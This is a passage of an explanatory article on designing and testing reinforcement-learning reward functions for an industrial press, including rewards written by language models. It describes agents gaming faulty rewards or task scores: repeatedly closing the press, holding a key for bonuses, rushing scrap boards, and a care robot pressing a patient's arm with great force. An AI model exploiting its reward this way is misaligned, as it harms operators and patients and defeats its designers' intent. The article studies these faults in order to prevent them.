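P is the number of pairs that the reward and the people rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the people's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Five hours make ten pairs. The first draft ranks nine of them the same way as the people and one the opposite way, so its score is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8.

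The score is 0.8, but the one wrong pair involves the worst hour on the list, so engineers should check which pairs are wrong as well as the score. All the hours should also start from the same state, because a potential-based hint could otherwise change their order.

A short list of runs can be enough if the runs differ in kind. In the grid with food and water, scores from 12 runs closely matched scores from 1,200. An industrial plant with more goals may need a longer list, which engineers could assemble from recorded shifts, runs by rejected agents and imagined failures.

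To test whether the score helps people choose a reward function, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to pick the better of two for the grid task. They chose correctly 65% of the time from the formulas alone and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. The experiment made ranking look easier than it is, because the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the task's own measure of success. The researchers also did not count the time a real expert would need to rank the runs.

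*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the score on a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Everyone could see the return for each recorded run, and six people also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

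This difference is less certain than it looks. In the group of five people that averaged 20%, the standard error was 20 percentage points, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never. If one more person had succeeded, the average would have doubled. The score also saved little effort, since people who had it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

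### Idleness, repetition and risk

A ranking covers only the behaviour that somebody thought of, so engineers should also calculate the returns for doing nothing, for repeating any rewarded step and for the plant's existing controller.

An idle press earns 0 under all three drafts, which is less than it earns in any productive hour without a jam. But the second draft has a serious fault, because a controller can earn 60 an hour by closing and reopening the press on the same board once a minute, while six good boards earn 24. The third draft removes the reward for closing and gives 4 for each good board, so repeated closing earns nothing.

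Suppose the current controller is a timer that holds every board slightly too long and makes five good boards an hour. Its reward is 20, the score the trained agent should beat.

Knox and colleagues also check how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose an agent makes six good boards in most hours, but in a fraction p of them it makes three and then jams. Under the third draft, its average return is 24(1 − p) − 8p, or 24 − 32p. This equals the timer's 20 when p is 1/8, so the reward would accept a jam every eight hours in exchange for one extra board in each of the other hours. If the operators would accept only one jam in 200 hours, the penalty has to be

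4/p − 12 = 4 × 200 − 12 = 788

instead of 20. All nine driving rewards failed a check like this. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17.

A penalty this large could make a half-trained agent stay idle, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small one and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, much as the waste-plant researchers changed their reward in stages. The engineers could also remove jams from the reward and set a separate limit on them.

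Designers should repeat these calculations with the discount factor the agent will use. At 0.95 per minute, three good boards at minutes 10, 20 and 30 are worth about 4.7 under the third draft. A jam at minute 35 subtracts 3.3, so the hour with a jam again scores higher than the idle one.

Knox and colleagues also recommend looking for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice. If the press reward penalised both scrap and wasted wood, it would count the same loss twice. They also advise writing down the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers they studied most closely did this thoroughly.

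### Watching the agent learn

During training, engineers should record every reward term and every plant measurement separately. Under the first draft of the reward, the return could rise from 20 to 40 while the number of good boards fell from five an hour to two, because the agent would earn 34 for closing the press and only 6 for good boards. Engineers who graphed only the total return would see an improvement and miss the drop in good boards. They should also log measurements that the reward leaves out, such as energy use and wear on the plates.

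If the agent does something unwanted, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded run and changing it just enough to remove the behaviour. If the original run has the higher return, the reward encourages the behaviour and needs correcting. If the altered run has the higher return, the agent has probably not learned to maximize its reward well enough.

The same paper warns against changing the goal just because agents then learn better. It accepts trial and error for hints that engineers keep separate from the goal, and it accepts changes to the goal when an agent's behaviour shows that the formula measures the wrong outcome. On the press, for example, engineers would have a good reason to change what counts as a good board if they found that an agent's boards passed inspection but warped a day later.

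### Comparing controllers and handing over

After training, engineers should compare the agent with the current controller on measures of plant performance rather than returns. Wegmann and colleagues used two such measures, waiting time and on-time delivery, in their search through 117 reward functions, but they also changed some of the agent's inputs to suit the reward. An agent rewarded for short waits received different information from one rewarded for punctuality, so some of the difference in their results may come from the inputs. Giving every agent the same information would make the comparison cleaner.

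Averages can hide the most important difference. The agent that makes six good boards an hour for seven hours, then makes three and jams in the eighth, averages 5.6 an hour. This is more than the timer's five, so the agent looks better on output, but a list of the worst hours would show the jams. Engineers should also compare results by shift, product and season, since an agent may do well overall and badly on a product it seldom handles.

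The next step is *shadow mode*, in which the agent receives live sensor readings and proposes actions while the old controller continues to run the plant. This can reveal stuck sensors, forbidden actions and situations that the simulator left out, but not what the agent's actions would have done. For example, if the agent proposes opening the press after seven minutes and the timer waits for nine, engineers can't tell whether the board would have been good after seven.

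Shadow mode also keeps the plant in states that the old controller produces, whereas an agent in control might soon move it into other states. A safer handover therefore starts with short supervised periods. The old controller should be ready to take over, as it was in the cooling trials.

### Keeping the checks as tests

The checks are most useful if engineers repeat them after every change. In 2022, Jaensch and colleagues proposed test-driven reward design for production systems. According to Wegmann and colleagues, engineers using this method develop the reward in small steps and check each version against test cases.

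For the press, the test cases could include the operators' ranking, the repeated closing and the limit on jams. If someone later adds a penalty of 0.5 for each minute the plates are hot, an hour that produces six good boards scores 24 − 30 = −6, while an idle press with cold plates scores 0. The ranking test then fails within seconds, before anyone spends a day training an agent that learns to switch the press off.

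Engineers can turn each new failure into another test. They can still adjust the formula until it passes every test without fixing the underlying fault, so they should set some ranked runs aside for a final check. Passing that check doesn't prove the reward is safe, because the agent may find behaviour unlike anything tested.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced an influential method, Eureka, in 2023. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one. A separate formula, the *task score*, rates the policies, and the language model uses the results to revise the best reward function.

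*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, follows one round of Eureka on a simulated robot learning to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and each was used to train a PPO policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model a record of how each term in that reward changed during training.

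The researchers then compared six published methods on simulated robots. Most performed similarly, and later rounds of revision improved the results less and less, probably because the language models mainly adjusted the weights in a sum. Of 30 design choices the researchers tested separately, only four clearly helped. One was keeping the saved version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward, rather than the final version.

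Other methods change what the language model has to write. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into stages and gives each a simpler reward. *MLREF* (2026) keeps a pool of reusable reward terms and can undo unsuccessful changes to that pool.

A single attempt at writing a reward function is unreliable. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average reward function their system wrote failed, so they needed several runs to find a good one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a common fault called reward flooding, in which small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In a grid where the agent had to use a key to open a door, one language model gave a continuing bonus for holding the key. This resembles the press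 that earned 60 for closing on the same board. In one example run, the success rate rose from 29% to 99% over several revisions.

Some systems screen rewards before training. CARD, one of the methods in the Edinburgh and Anthropic comparison, checks whether a new reward ranks successful runs from earlier rounds above failed ones. This is an automated version of the operators' ranking, but it can only use behaviour from earlier agents.

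Industrial examples are still scarce. *DScheLLM* (2026) describes a system by Hong and Li in which a language model writes potential-based rewards for job-shop scheduling. Such rewards are a sensible safeguard when used correctly, because even a badly chosen potential function does not change which schedule is best.

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a review of research relevant to manufacturing, includes one method tested on physical robots, LAMARL. It uses a language model to write both a starting policy and a reward for a group of robots that arrange themselves into shapes. The review reports that LAMARL made learning much more efficient. It also reports that an earlier reward-writing method, Text2Reward, has not been extended to divide credit among several agents. A factory with several controllers would need a way to divide credit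 among them.

### When the task score is wrong

Automated reward design searches for the reward function R that maximises

E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R, F is the task score, and E is the average over training runs and test episodes. The reward no longer has to describe what the operators want, because the search judges it only by the policy it produces. The task score F has to describe what they want instead, so a fault in F can lead the search to choose a harmful reward.

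Suppose the engineers let a language model design the press reward and use the number of boards unloaded per hour as the task score. An agent trained on one candidate reward makes six good boards an hour and scores 6. An agent trained on another rushes and makes eight boards, three of them scrap, and scores 8. The search keeps the second reward and discards the one the operators would have chosen. Trying more candidates makes this more likely, because each is another chance to find a policy that exploits the score.

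The Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers found this problem in standard robot benchmarks. Two of them watched videos of trained policies and rated how well and how naturally each did its task. On humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75%, and all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These scored about as well, which shows that the fault was in the task score and did not depend on the language models or the training.

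The study had only two raters, both from the research team, so it can't show how common such policies are. An odd movement may also be harmless in a plant. But another policy, for a robot that scratches a patient's itch, scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Some systems replace the task score with a vision model that rates video of the agent. This removes the need for a formula, but the video has to show whether the agent succeeded. In the same study, people's ratings of success from video correlated with the task score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks, where success depends on things such as force and speed that are hard to judge by eye. A video of the hot press would have the same weakness, because it couldn't show whether the glue had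 set. The researchers also found that a vision model had been rating clips in which the camera angle hid the result, which they noticed only by watching the clips themselves.

A second measure can expose a faulty task score. The scratching policy did poorly on a separate formula for human preferences that came with the benchmark. Engineers could likewise test the glue on a sample of boards and keep the results out of the automated search. If they repeatedly used those results to choose between rewards, the glue test would become part of the task score, and they would need another independent check.
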